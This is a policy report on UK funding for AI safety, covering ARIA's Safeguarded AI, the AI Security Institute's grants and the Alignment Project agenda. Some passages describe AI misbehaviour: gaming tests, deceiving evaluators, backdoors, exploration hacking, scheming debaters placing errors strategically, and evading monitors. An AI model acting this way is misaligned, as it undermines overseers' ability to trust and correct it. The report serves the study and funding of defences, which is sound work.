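### The November 2025 pivot

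ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to pay a team to develop the AI skills the gatekeeper needed, but he now expected many of those skills to appear soon without ARIA's help. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have rejected every applicant.

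ARIA moved the money to the tools, and Dalrymple widened their purpose. The original tools were for proving properties of physical systems under computer control, such as power grids, and the new ones would also cover ordinary software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power stations, water systems and air traffic control.

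The argument from faster progress is stronger for some parts of the cancelled work than for others. AI companies have their own reasons to make models better at mathematics and at writing proofs. They have less reason to train a grid controller that sacrifices some performance to stay within a provable limit. Dalrymple said only that "many" of the necessary capabilities would arrive by default, and he did not explain who would develop the rest.

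The decision shows how freely ARIA can steer a field. Dalrymple says he raised his doubts with a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer, who suggested stopping at once, and that the chief executive agreed in a single call. Few research councils could drop an £18 million competition that quickly. Because ARIA's leaders have this freedom, their independence is important.

In September 2026 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked how officials had assessed Matt Clifford's conflict of interest before letting him chair ARIA while working for Anthropic, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. McDonald replied that officials had assessed the conflict after learning of the job on 31 July and that ARIA would not agree any partnerships with Anthropic before Clifford left, although the committee's chair had said when Clifford resigned that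 "questions remain", according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

### The May 2026 thesis

ARIA then let the applications strand's first-phase projects finish but dropped the planned second phase, which would have tested gatekeepers in fields such as energy and clinical trials. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded him as director.

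In *Safeguarded AI*, a new version of the thesis from May 2026, Ammann gave two reasons for the changes. The first was the pace of AI progress, which had led ARIA to move the £18 million. The second was that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely", so the programme would work on societal resilience instead.

The second reason matters more for the programme's relation to alignment. A gatekeeper protects people only from AI that passes through it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says that the original plan relied on the possibility that companies would not make dangerous AI openly available, and that events have disproved this. Anyone who can download a powerful model can use it without submitting its plans to a gatekeeper for proof. If people can do this, it makes sense to secure the systems they might attack.

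Dalrymple had always wanted verified AI to help society withstand rogue AIs, but he had treated this resilience as the last stage of a plan that also restricted how people used powerful AI. Ammann kept the aim of resilience but stopped waiting for those restrictions. She now describes the problem as a gap between how much software AI agents write and how much of it people can verify as correct.

Under its new thesis, the programme covers tooling and applications, and it will end in late 2027. The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. Proofs would be stored in a shared database that accepts a new theorem only after checking it. People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. The applications begin with cybersecurity and may later extend to energy, transport, medical devices and scientific models.

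Ammann chose cybersecurity partly because formal verification already had a success there. In the HACMS programme, the US defence research agency DARPA funded verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, and the verified parts withstood attacks by experts. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple announced the pivot.

### The cybersecurity call

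ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), opened on 20 May. ARIA wanted three to six "blue teams" to build important software and prove it secure, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. A separate "red team" would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack what they built. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team builds and verifies for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue team spends the last week studying the results and agreeing a new target with ARIA.

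One of ARIA's suggested targets was a verified version of the internet-facing part of SSH. Administrators use SSH to log in to servers remotely, so a single flaw can give an attacker control of many machines. The team would assume that an unauthenticated attacker can send the server any sequence of bytes, and prove that no sequence lets the attacker in or causes undefined behaviour.

This kind of work is rare because it is expensive. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with only 9,300 lines of code. ARIA expects AI to make such projects much cheaper, and cited a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose language models wrote verified programs for 82 per cent of tasks in one verification language and 27 per cent in another. It also argued that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a small checker can test a proof regardless of who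 or what wrote it. This applies the gatekeeper argument to software instead of an AI's plan.

Demand, or at least the budget, seems to have exceeded ARIA's expectations. By November 2026 ARIA had funded eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The advertised sums don't reliably indicate final spending. The theory and platform calls, the transferred £18 million and the £22 million already come to £57.7 million, not counting any money for the social strand, the first-phase applications or new awards.

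ARIA is still accepting proposals from blue teams. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the autumn round closed on 31 October 2026 and applicants were to hear by 30 November. As of early December, ARIA had not set dates for the next round. It expects to fund only a small number of further projects and may fund none in a given round.

Academics may apply, alone or with companies, but the rules give them little choice of subject. ARIA rejects projects without meaningful formal assurances, projects whose main product is a tool, and prototypes with no plausible route to use. Teams must also do most of the work in Britain and publish their specifications and proofs. Specialists in secure operating systems could apply with little change to their research, but mathematicians who study how models acquire goals would have to switch subjects.

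### What a proof leaves out

The main technical objection to Safeguarded AI also applied to the road-sign proof, but a gap can now be in the world model as well as in the specification. In the town with two power lines, the model assumed that the lines fail independently. Suppose that storms create a 1 in 200 chance of losing both in the same hour. The true risk of a blackout at full demand is then at least 0.005, five times the limit, even though every step of the proof is still correct. The specification also has a gap, because it covers only one town. An AI could keep that town supplied by drawing so much power that the next town loses it.

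Andrew Dickson made the general case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum. Proofs work well in mathematics and inside computers because people wrote their rules, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with perfect rules, Dickson argued, engineers could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about an AI system in the real world. He was puzzled that leading advocates had mostly dismissed limits that working engineers had understood for decades.

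Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, replied in the comments that he agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew different conclusions. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods so far was some evidence of serious obstacles. But he expected that within a decade adversaries would be much more powerful, making proofs more necessary, and AI systems would be much better at mathematics, making proofs easier to produce. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that formal verification is too laborious. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about missing rules and measurements, because even an AI that is excellent at proofs would still need data on how often storms bring down both lines.

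Advocates can also appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a system is safe in every situation the axioms allow, a proof of its safety exists, and a good enough AI might find it. Dickson's objection applies here too, because the theorem only covers proofs from a given set of axioms, and he doubts that anyone can write adequate ones.

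The original design included safeguards beyond the theorem. Dalrymple limited the first applications to fields that scientists already understand and can measure, and ruled out any in which small errors in the starting conditions make predictions unreliable. He also wanted software to compare incoming data with the world model while the system was running. In the town, such a monitor might detect wind speeds outside the range the engineers had considered and hand control to the backup before the lines came down. These measures reduce the risk from a faulty model, but they depend on judgement and monitoring, so the whole arrangement is less certain than the proof it contains.

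Max Tegmark, another co-author, addressed a different doubt, whether anyone can prove much about a neural network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he described a small experiment in which researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated method to turn what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He concluded that governments could require quantitative safety bounds for the most powerful AI, as they do for medicines. Unlike addition, though, a requirement such as "do not harm the patient" has no exact, undisputed specification.

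ARIA now concedes much of Dickson's point. In the cybersecurity call, it warned that the specification may be incomplete, that the team may have overlooked an attack method, and that basic assumptions may fail in use. This is why ARIA pays a red team to attack software that already comes with a proof.

It has also moved to a field where the objection is weaker. An attacker who can only send data to a computer faces a system that people designed, and engineers can in principle describe everything it might do. The proof still requires somebody to turn the processor's description into mathematics, and chip makers often write that description as hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. ARIA also excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit bad settings or tamper with suppliers, and the remaining kind accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyber-attacks, according to the estimates it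 cites.

The narrower programme is therefore more likely to achieve its goals, but those goals have less to do with AI. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, anticipated this trade-off in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thought some proposals for provable safety would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomed the idea of using AI to produce verified software, but said it was "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety".

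### Is it alignment research?

Much of the original programme was alignment research in the broad sense. Dalrymple wanted to keep AI within limits that people had chosen, even if it became far more capable than they were. The gatekeeper resembles AI control in this respect. The cancelled machine-learning strand went further, because the winning team would have changed the AI systems themselves by training them to meet specifications. But most of the theory grants fit formal verification better, because their recipients study how to state and prove properties of any complex system.

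Very little of the funded work was on motivational alignment, and this was deliberate. ARIA wanted methods that would work whatever the AI wants, so it had no reason to fund research into what the AI wants. The nearest exception was Vanessa Kosoy's project on learning-theoretic AI safety, since Kosoy's wider work is aimed at developing a mathematical theory of agents and their goals. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed the project as closed. This is weak evidence of a change in ARIA's priorities, because ARIA had said the pivot would not affect existing tooling contracts, and several projects on pure verification had closed too.

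Today the programme is mainly formal verification for AI security. The work typically examines whether an attacker can break a piece of software, which would be useful to know even if every AI system were perfectly aligned. Some peripheral alignment work remains. The project on containing AI agents is close to AI control, and Ammann's plans for the tools include software for scalable oversight, which would help people follow research that AI agents carry out much faster than humans could.

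Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train models on the tools, because a model that must prove its code correct has fewer ways to cheat than one that only has to pass tests. This training might reduce one cause of misaligned behaviour. It would also make the models more capable, which is presumably why he expected the companies to be interested.

The pivot is good evidence for part of the reconstructed criticism. Within a year, ARIA redirected the unspent money from a large programme on controlling advanced AI to general verification tools and cybersecurity. Counting all £59 million as alignment funding therefore relies on the outdated 2024 plan. But the pivot took little away from research on motives, because the programme had never funded much of it.

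Ammann does not suggest that proofs have made such research unnecessary. She lists as open questions how far AI agents can speed up verification, which she says "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", and whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. Safeguarded AI funds little of the research that would answer these questions, but ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, which does fund it.

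## The AI Security Institute: its security remit and smaller grants

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers changed less than the new name suggests, and most of what they cut was work on bias. The name is still the most obvious evidence for anyone who suspects that British funders prefer security to alignment, especially since AISI runs the main public fund for alignment research.

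### What ministers changed

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle presented safety as a condition of economic growth. He rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation, but said none of this would be possible unless Britain could mitigate the risks of AI.

The practical changes were modest. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would study crime and security risks with the Home Office. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* lists other partners, including the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. It also quotes the government as saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

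Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. These are all examples of people misusing AI, not of AI systems pursuing aims of their own.

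Ministers and the institute's leaders also said that little was changing. In a written statement, Kyle (2025) said the new name reflected "the priorities that they have always focused on". He left bias to other government work, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security".

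This is hard to reconcile with the institute's original remit. When the government launched the institute in November 2023, its stated task was to explore risks including social harms, as eWeek points out. Either the remit narrowed in 2025, or the institute had never done much about part of it. If Hogarth was right about what the institute had focused on from the start, the second explanation is more likely, and the new name mostly described work already under way.

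### What the critics feared

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI benefit society, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He also connected the new name with Britain's refusal, shortly before, to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. He thought the government was turning from safety to national security.

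The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected to the AI Security Institute's military connections. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the organisation took the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. It argued that such systems could themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

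Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made nearly the opposite complaint. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, she argued that the institute already focused too much on a narrow set of risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

Someone worried about misaligned AI would have had a different reason for concern, which can be inferred from Kyle's letter. If an institute defines serious risk as the misuse of AI by criminals and hostile states, it will hire people who understand them and judge a model by how much it could help them. A model that is poor at hacking but deceives its developers might come to seem a minor problem. On this argument, the institute would have lost its alignment work gradually, without a minister needing to announce it.

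### What the institute did afterwards

Birtwistle's fear was well founded, since the government had said that bias was no longer a focus. But the institute kept studying how AI affects society. It ran large-scale experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, and published the results in *Science*. Persuasion matters for security because a hostile state could use persuasive models to influence voters. Bias in a recruitment tool has no such connection to security, which may be why the institute dropped bias but kept studying persuasion.

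The reconstructed fear about alignment has less support. Of the solutions AISI works on, safeguards fit Kyle's examples well because they mostly stop people from misusing a model, but control and alignment fit them badly because there is little reason to study either unless the AI system itself might be the source of the danger. AISI also refers to the "capabilities and impacts of advanced AI" in its general description of its work, which is broader than crime and national security.

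The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, deals with companies that use AI to build AI. Agents already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. Researchers would call this process recursive self-improvement if it needed no human involvement. The institute is unsure how far or how fast this will go, and says progress could slow down as well as speed up.

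The primer gives two reasons for concern. Progress might outrun people's ability to measure what models can do and to test safety measures. Each generation of AI systems also shapes the next more as the systems do more of the work. For example, a coding agent that aims only to pass tests might reward its successor for passing tests too, if a company asked it to design the successor's training. The fault would then spread without an attacker or a criminal. This is a question about alignment, although the primer is an explanation for governments and the public, not alignment research.

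The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, then raised the subject with the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter of 29 November. The letter, which the institute published as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, contains the warning about the limits of current safety techniques and figures on how quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks. Woollacott (2026) reports those figures in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. But the directors' main conclusion, which they said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", was that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee, and The Straits Times quotes it.

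Burnham responded by proposing four guardrails for an international agreement. The first, according to the Prime Minister's Office, is that "AI does what we want" and that people can notice when it goes wrong and intervene. His response did not use the word "alignment", but the quoted words are close to a definition of it, and the rest describes oversight and control. Less than two years after Kyle explained the institute's purpose with examples of weapons, hacking and fraud, its directors were briefing a prime minister on systems that people might be unable to control.

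This is good evidence that the institute still takes misaligned AI seriously, but weaker evidence about how it spends its money, since an organisation can warn about one risk while assigning most of its staff to another. DSIT's budget plans list the institute's funding as a single line, £60 million a year from 2026/27, and don't divide it between testing models, studying crime and working on alignment. In any case, academics depend more on the research AISI will fund them to do than on its in-house work.

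### Systemic Safety Grants

AISI's oldest grant scheme, on societal resilience, predates the change of name. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, announced it at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, nine months before Kyle's speech. Carter reports in *UK Putting £8.5M Into Research That Helps Protect Society From AI Risks* that researchers could apply for up to £8.5 million in total to study how to protect society from risks such as deepfakes and cyber-attacks. UKRI and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, were partners.

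Donelan reasoned that the institute had built its system for evaluating models and should now make AI safe "across the whole of society". Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped to lead the programme. His centre studies threats to humanity's survival, including those from AI, so his involvement counts against the idea that security officials pushed the institute towards resilience. Some researchers who worry about extreme risks evidently see resilience as part of the answer.

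A systemic risk arises from the way many AI systems and institutions interact. Suppose ten banks each use a different AI system to manage their trading, and each system has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious fault on a given day. If the faults are independent, the chance that all ten banks fail together is

0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰,

which is practically zero. Now suppose all ten buy the same system, and any fault in it affects every customer at once. Each bank still faces a 1 in 100 risk, so an auditor who examines one bank will notice no change. But the chance that all ten fail on the same day is now also 1 in 100.

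Better assurance of each bank's system would not reveal this problem. Alignment research would remove only some of its causes, because the shared fault could be an ordinary bug, an attack or a misaligned aim. A researcher funded to study systemic safety might recommend that banks use different suppliers, or that the regulator arrange a way to halt trading. Both measures would help whatever the cause, without anyone needing to understand the model.

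AISI selected 20 projects, each eligible for up to £200,000, so their grants total at most £4 million, less than half of the sum Donelan announced. Some of the difference may be due to her plan to develop the most promising proposals into longer projects, which could receive further funding.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI opened its Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after its change of name, so the fund's wording is a better guide to the new remit. The fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations in Britain and abroad. AISI says it will support research on "four critical AI security challenges". It justifies this research by citing failures or misuse of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, and attackers who manipulate AI systems or get past their safeguards.

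The fund is less restrictive than this suggests. AISI describes its subject elsewhere as unresolved questions in "AI safety and security", and welcomes proposals on other topics. The main phrases in the two schemes fall under the sorting rule as follows:

| Scheme | Scope wording | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | "increase societal resilience to AI-related risks" | Societal resilience |
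| Systemic Safety Grants | methods to ensure that AI systems "operate safely and predictably at scale" | Assurance, perhaps some alignment |
| Challenge Fund | "cyber-attacks and AI misuse" | AI security |
| Challenge Fund | "other innovative topics relevant to the safe and secure development of AI systems" | Any of the five, including alignment |

A proposal on scheming would probably be eligible for the Challenge Fund, and the applicant could fairly easily describe it as security research. The proposal would be a poor fit for the Systemic Safety Grants unless it concerned how institutions cope with a scheming model.

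The scope wording shows only what applicants may propose, and the funded projects could differ. AISI's grants page gives the number of Systemic Safety projects but not their titles. AISI also funds a project on cooperative behaviour that employs Richard Willis, the former King's College London student. That project is alignment research if the researchers are trying to give AI agents cooperative aims, but it is closer to resilience if they are studying how a market or a power grid copes with agents that don't cooperate.

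The Challenge Fund's payment terms may influence applicants as much as its list of topics. AISI pays monthly in arrears, provided the team reports on agreed milestones, which suits researchers who can predict what they will have finished by a given month. A team measuring how often attackers get past a model's safeguards can promise to test a certain number of models by June. A theorist studying why training produces one aim and not another may have nothing to report by then except that an idea did not work. The payment terms therefore favour measurement over theory, even if every reviewer prefers alignment.

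AISI also asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". A funder that applied this rule strictly would mostly pay academics to do something new, and would have more influence over a field than would be expected from its budget. But almost any applicant can argue that a project needs the money, so the rule may change how people write proposals more than what they study.

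The grants are small. The maximum is a third of what UKRI offered for a project on explainable AI in August 2026, and less than a tenth of what ARIA offered each team building verified software. A maximum grant might pay for one or two researchers for a year. An established professor is unlikely to change fields for that, but a postdoctoral researcher could choose their next project because of it. The process is quick, though, and applicants who pass both stages can expect a decision in about ten weeks. AISI may also provide computing power, which matters to academics who want to experiment on large models.

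### The October 2026 package

AISI's small grants are a poor guide to how fast its own budget is about to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, announced £120 million for the institute on top of the £240 million DSIT had already planned to give it over the four years to 2029/30. The announcement does not include a timetable for the new money. If it is spread over the same four years, the institute's average budget will rise from £60 million a year to £90 million.

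The money for AISI was one of several items under the heading of AI security:

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect and respond to biological threats |
| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to improve cyber defences |
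| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Using AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the economy |

These total £415 million, of which AISI receives 29 per cent, biosecurity 40 per cent and the two cyber programmes 31 per cent. Other totals, such as the Prime Minister's £500 million, cover a different set of items. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) gives a figure of more than £700 million, but that includes support for British technology companies.

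HM Treasury earmarks none of the £120 million for university grants or alignment. It says AISI will use the money to understand AI's capabilities and risks "through its testing and research", and mentions testing new systems and developing technical standards. Testing and standards are assurance, while "research" could include alignment. AISI could pass some of the money to universities through its existing schemes, or spend all of it on its own staff and computers. The £120 million should not be counted as funding for either assurance or alignment until AISI says how it will divide the money.

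Much of the rest is not AI safety research in the sense of the sorting rule. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit that will use advanced AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million to it, largely in credits for their models. The laboratory will address natural diseases as well as threats that AI makes worse. Its work would make society more resilient if somebody used a model to design a dangerous virus, but the same work applied to a natural pandemic would be ordinary public health.

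The cyber programmes are similar, because they use AI to defend other computer systems. The National Cyber Shield includes a £25 million challenge fund, which is separate from AISI's Challenge Fund. It will support British "AI and cyber security innovators", which suggests companies more than university departments. The laboratory intends to work with academic institutions, so it may create more opportunities for university biologists than for researchers who study how models acquire goals.

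The government's reasons had changed little since Munich. HM Treasury argued that Britain would gain the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, public services and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. It said this protection would give investors confidence and encourage companies and public services to adopt AI. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, added that Britain could not rely entirely on foreign technology. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, spoke of staying ahead of "those who seek to use AI to do us harm".

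This reasoning gives ministers a clearer case for defences than for alignment research. They can name the hospital or power station that each defence programme protects, while the results of alignment research protect nobody until a developer uses them. Jarvis's phrase also implies a human enemy. A minister who thought it described the whole danger would see little reason to study the aims of AI systems themselves.

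The directors gave the missing reason in their letter five weeks later, but the measures Burnham announced in response mostly followed the older argument. Abroad, he sought an agreement on human control, and the institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. At home, he promised a review of every department's cyber defences, stricter cyber security rules for essential services and a national cyber plan on 9 December. He announced no new grants for alignment research. He had immediate reason to concentrate on cyber security, because an attack, probably with the help of AI, had just forced services at the work and pensions department offline. The Budget had also settled the funding a month before the directors wrote.

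## The Alignment Project: the main public fund for alignment research

AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025 and announced 60 grants in February 2026. The fund was closed to applicants when AISI's directors wrote to Burnham. UKRI and ARIA also contribute, so all three bodies in the reconstructed criticism have funded the research they are accused of neglecting. No other programme is stronger evidence against the criticism, though the strength of that evidence depends largely on what the grants pay for, who provides the money and whether there will be more.

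### What the fund covers

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* gives the fund two goals. The first, AI control, is to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security", even when they attempt to. The second, which is very close to motivational alignment, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions "in the first place". With the second goal, AISI invited applications on a subject that UKRI had left out of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems themes and that Dalrymple had designed his gatekeeper to do without.

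Ministers justified the fund with arguments they already used for assurance and security. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Peter Kyle linked alignment to national security, five months after citing criminals and hostile states to explain the institute's new name. Kanishka Narayan later argued that distrust is one of the biggest barriers to adopting AI and that alignment research "tackles this head-on". So a case based on growth and adoption doesn't have to favour assurance, although ministers said less about which hospital or company would use the results.

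The fund's scope is loose. AISI accepted proposals on software security, hardware security and data privacy if applicants could link them to AI safety and security risks. It also welcomed studies of governance and international relations. Some of the 60 grants may therefore belong in other classes under the sorting rule.

### From 800 proposals to 60 grants

Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed on 10 September. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* required every applicant to send an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Universities, non-profit organisations and companies in any country could apply. Independent researchers could too, and AISI offered to match them with an organisation to hold the grant.

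AISI researchers known as research sponsors judged these short proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. A proposal had to pass all five criteria, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI had planned to announce the shortlist about a week after the deadline, which would have given the sponsors about a week to read up to a million words.

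Each shortlisted applicant then had about a month to develop a full application with a sponsor, who could suggest changes to the research question, methods and budget. A panel assessed the application, and a selection board made the decision. AISI kept sponsors off the panel so that they could not argue for projects they had helped to shape.

The AI Security Institute received proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its figures give these success rates:

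| Stage | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of interest | More than 800 | |
| Shortlisted | 101 | At most 12.6% of proposals |
| Funded | 60 | 59.4% of the shortlist |

Overall, at most 7.5 per cent of proposals won a grant. At least 94 per cent of the rejections came at the first stage, so AISI's own researchers had far more influence on the outcome than the independent panel. Applicants who missed the shortlist received no individual feedback, so it is hard to tell whether AISI rejected good proposals on, say, interpretability because it preferred theory, or whether most of the 700 or so it turned away were weak.

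Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, so the largest were five times the maximum from AISI's Challenge Fund. The two funds had the same payment terms, which could be awkward for theorists, but AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment and would accept research papers as a project's output.

The recommended project length may have been a bigger obstacle. AISI suggested four to six months for projects it funded directly and six to 24 months for projects in general, though neither was a strict limit. A university can easily take four months to hire a postdoctoral researcher. When applicants pointed this out, AISI agreed that they could include recruitment in their timetables. The grants could also pay doctoral students while they worked on a project, but not for a full four-year PhD, which UKRI's doctoral centres offer to students of assurance.

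### An agenda that starts with theory

AISI organised its research agenda by academic discipline, in rough order from the most theoretical to the most empirical. A mathematician or psychologist who had never worked on AI safety could go straight to questions in a familiar field. The agenda begins with subjects such as information theory, cryptography and complexity theory, and ends with experiments on language models. These are some of the questions it covers, in plainer words:

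| Field | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Complexity theory | When can a weak judge reliably supervise a much more capable system? |
| Economics and game theory | How do rules and incentives change what an AI system does? |
| Learning theory | Why does training reach one solution and not another that scores equally well? |
| Cognitive science | How do the consistent mistakes of human judges distort training? |
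| Interpretability | When is a partial explanation of a network good enough to rely on? |
| Benchmark design | How can a test work on a model that may be trying to deceive the testers? |
| Experiments on models | Does a model misbehave persistently, or has somebody just tricked it once? |

The theoretical fields also cover interpretability and deception. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI expects that researchers may come to understand a model's overall structure without understanding every part. They could represent the model as a small, readable circuit that calls on components nobody can fully explain, and try to prove when conclusions drawn from the circuit are reliable. The same part of the agenda covers backdoors, which make a model behave differently when it receives a particular input. It may be impossible to detect a backdoor before that input arrives, and AISI wants to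 know when a defence is still possible.

On the empirical side, UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* includes tests for models that try to deceive people. In a related area on experiments, UK AISI wants researchers to distinguish "pervasive, coherent and directed misbehaviour", where the model itself has a harmful aim, from the effects of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training.

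The organisers explain the mix in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, where they say they deliberately concentrated on "areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, was more specific when he advertised an AISI conference to users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, wrote that a core theme was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people new to the subject. He thought verification could help by checking the proofs of theorems about safety and by hardening the computer systems that safety work depends on. This report would count research on hardening as AI security, even if the Alignment Project funded it.

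*Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the agenda "surprisingly theoretical / broad". But if AI companies already pay for a lot of interpretability and experimental work, a public fund can achieve more by bringing in complexity theorists whom nobody else would have asked. This choice rests on the organisers' opinion of what others undervalue, though, and they do not say how they measured this. AISI warns applicants not to judge a field's importance by how much detail it gets, because that mostly reflects where AISI's own researchers and their collaborators have worked.

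### Debate, a worked example

Much of the detail on complexity theory concerns debate, a method of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. Training rewards the winner. If an opponent can reliably expose lies, the systems should learn to be honest, even on questions too hard for the judge to answer alone.

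Suppose a system states the total of a million entries in a ledger, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the entries. Instead, the first system must give subtotals for ten blocks of 100,000 entries each, and the judge checks that the ten subtotals add up to the claimed total. If they do and the total is still wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong as well. The opponent picks that block, the first system divides it into ten smaller blocks, and the process repeats. Each round cuts the number of disputed entries to a tenth, so after six rounds the number left is

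1,000,000 ÷ 10⁶ = 1.

The judge looks up that entry in the ledger. The judge has now caught an error in a million-entry calculation by doing six short sums and one check.

This only works if the opponent can find the faulty block. Suppose the first system now claims that a huge number is prime, when the number is really the product of two different primes. Quick tests can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so the opponent knows that the claim is false. The first system divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Under the rules, the opponent must choose one range to dispute, but it has no idea where the factor is. If every range is equally likely, the chance of choosing correctly in two successive rounds is

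0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The false claim survives 99 times out of 100, and training rewards the system for making it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a different game in 2025, called prover-estimator debate. The prover still divides its claim into parts, but the estimator only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, not find the false one. The prover then challenges an estimate as too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 90 per cent chance of containing no factor. Bluffing no longer works because the prover does not know where the factor is either, so it cannot tell which estimates to challenge.

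Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that when both sides play their best strategies, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. The theorem depends on demanding assumptions, and AISI hoped to pay researchers to weaken them or find ways around them. The open problems include:

- **Computing power.** The estimator needs a certain factor more of it than the prover, which is a problem if the prover is the most powerful system available.
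- **Independent evidence.** The prover needs several separate pieces of evidence, so that a small error in one estimate does not overturn the conclusion. In practice, ten reports that look independent may all rely on the same faulty measurement.
- **Honest uncertainty.** For questions with no provably correct answer, the current theorems promise nothing. AISI would like a proof that the debate at least produces the model's genuine best guess.
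- **Human error.** Judges tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a debater could learn to exploit them.
- **Exploration hacking.** A debater might hold back its best answers so that training never gets the chance to reinforce them, which would be a form of scheming.

A grant for one of these problems would mostly pay for a theorist's time. Under the sorting rule the work is alignment research, because the proofs are meant to shape what a model learns to do. But solving all five would not show what any particular model is trying to do. A debate that gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time might be acceptable if its errors were random, but a scheming model could make its errors on the questions where they would do the most damage. Researchers would therefore still need to run experiments on real models or examine their internal workings.

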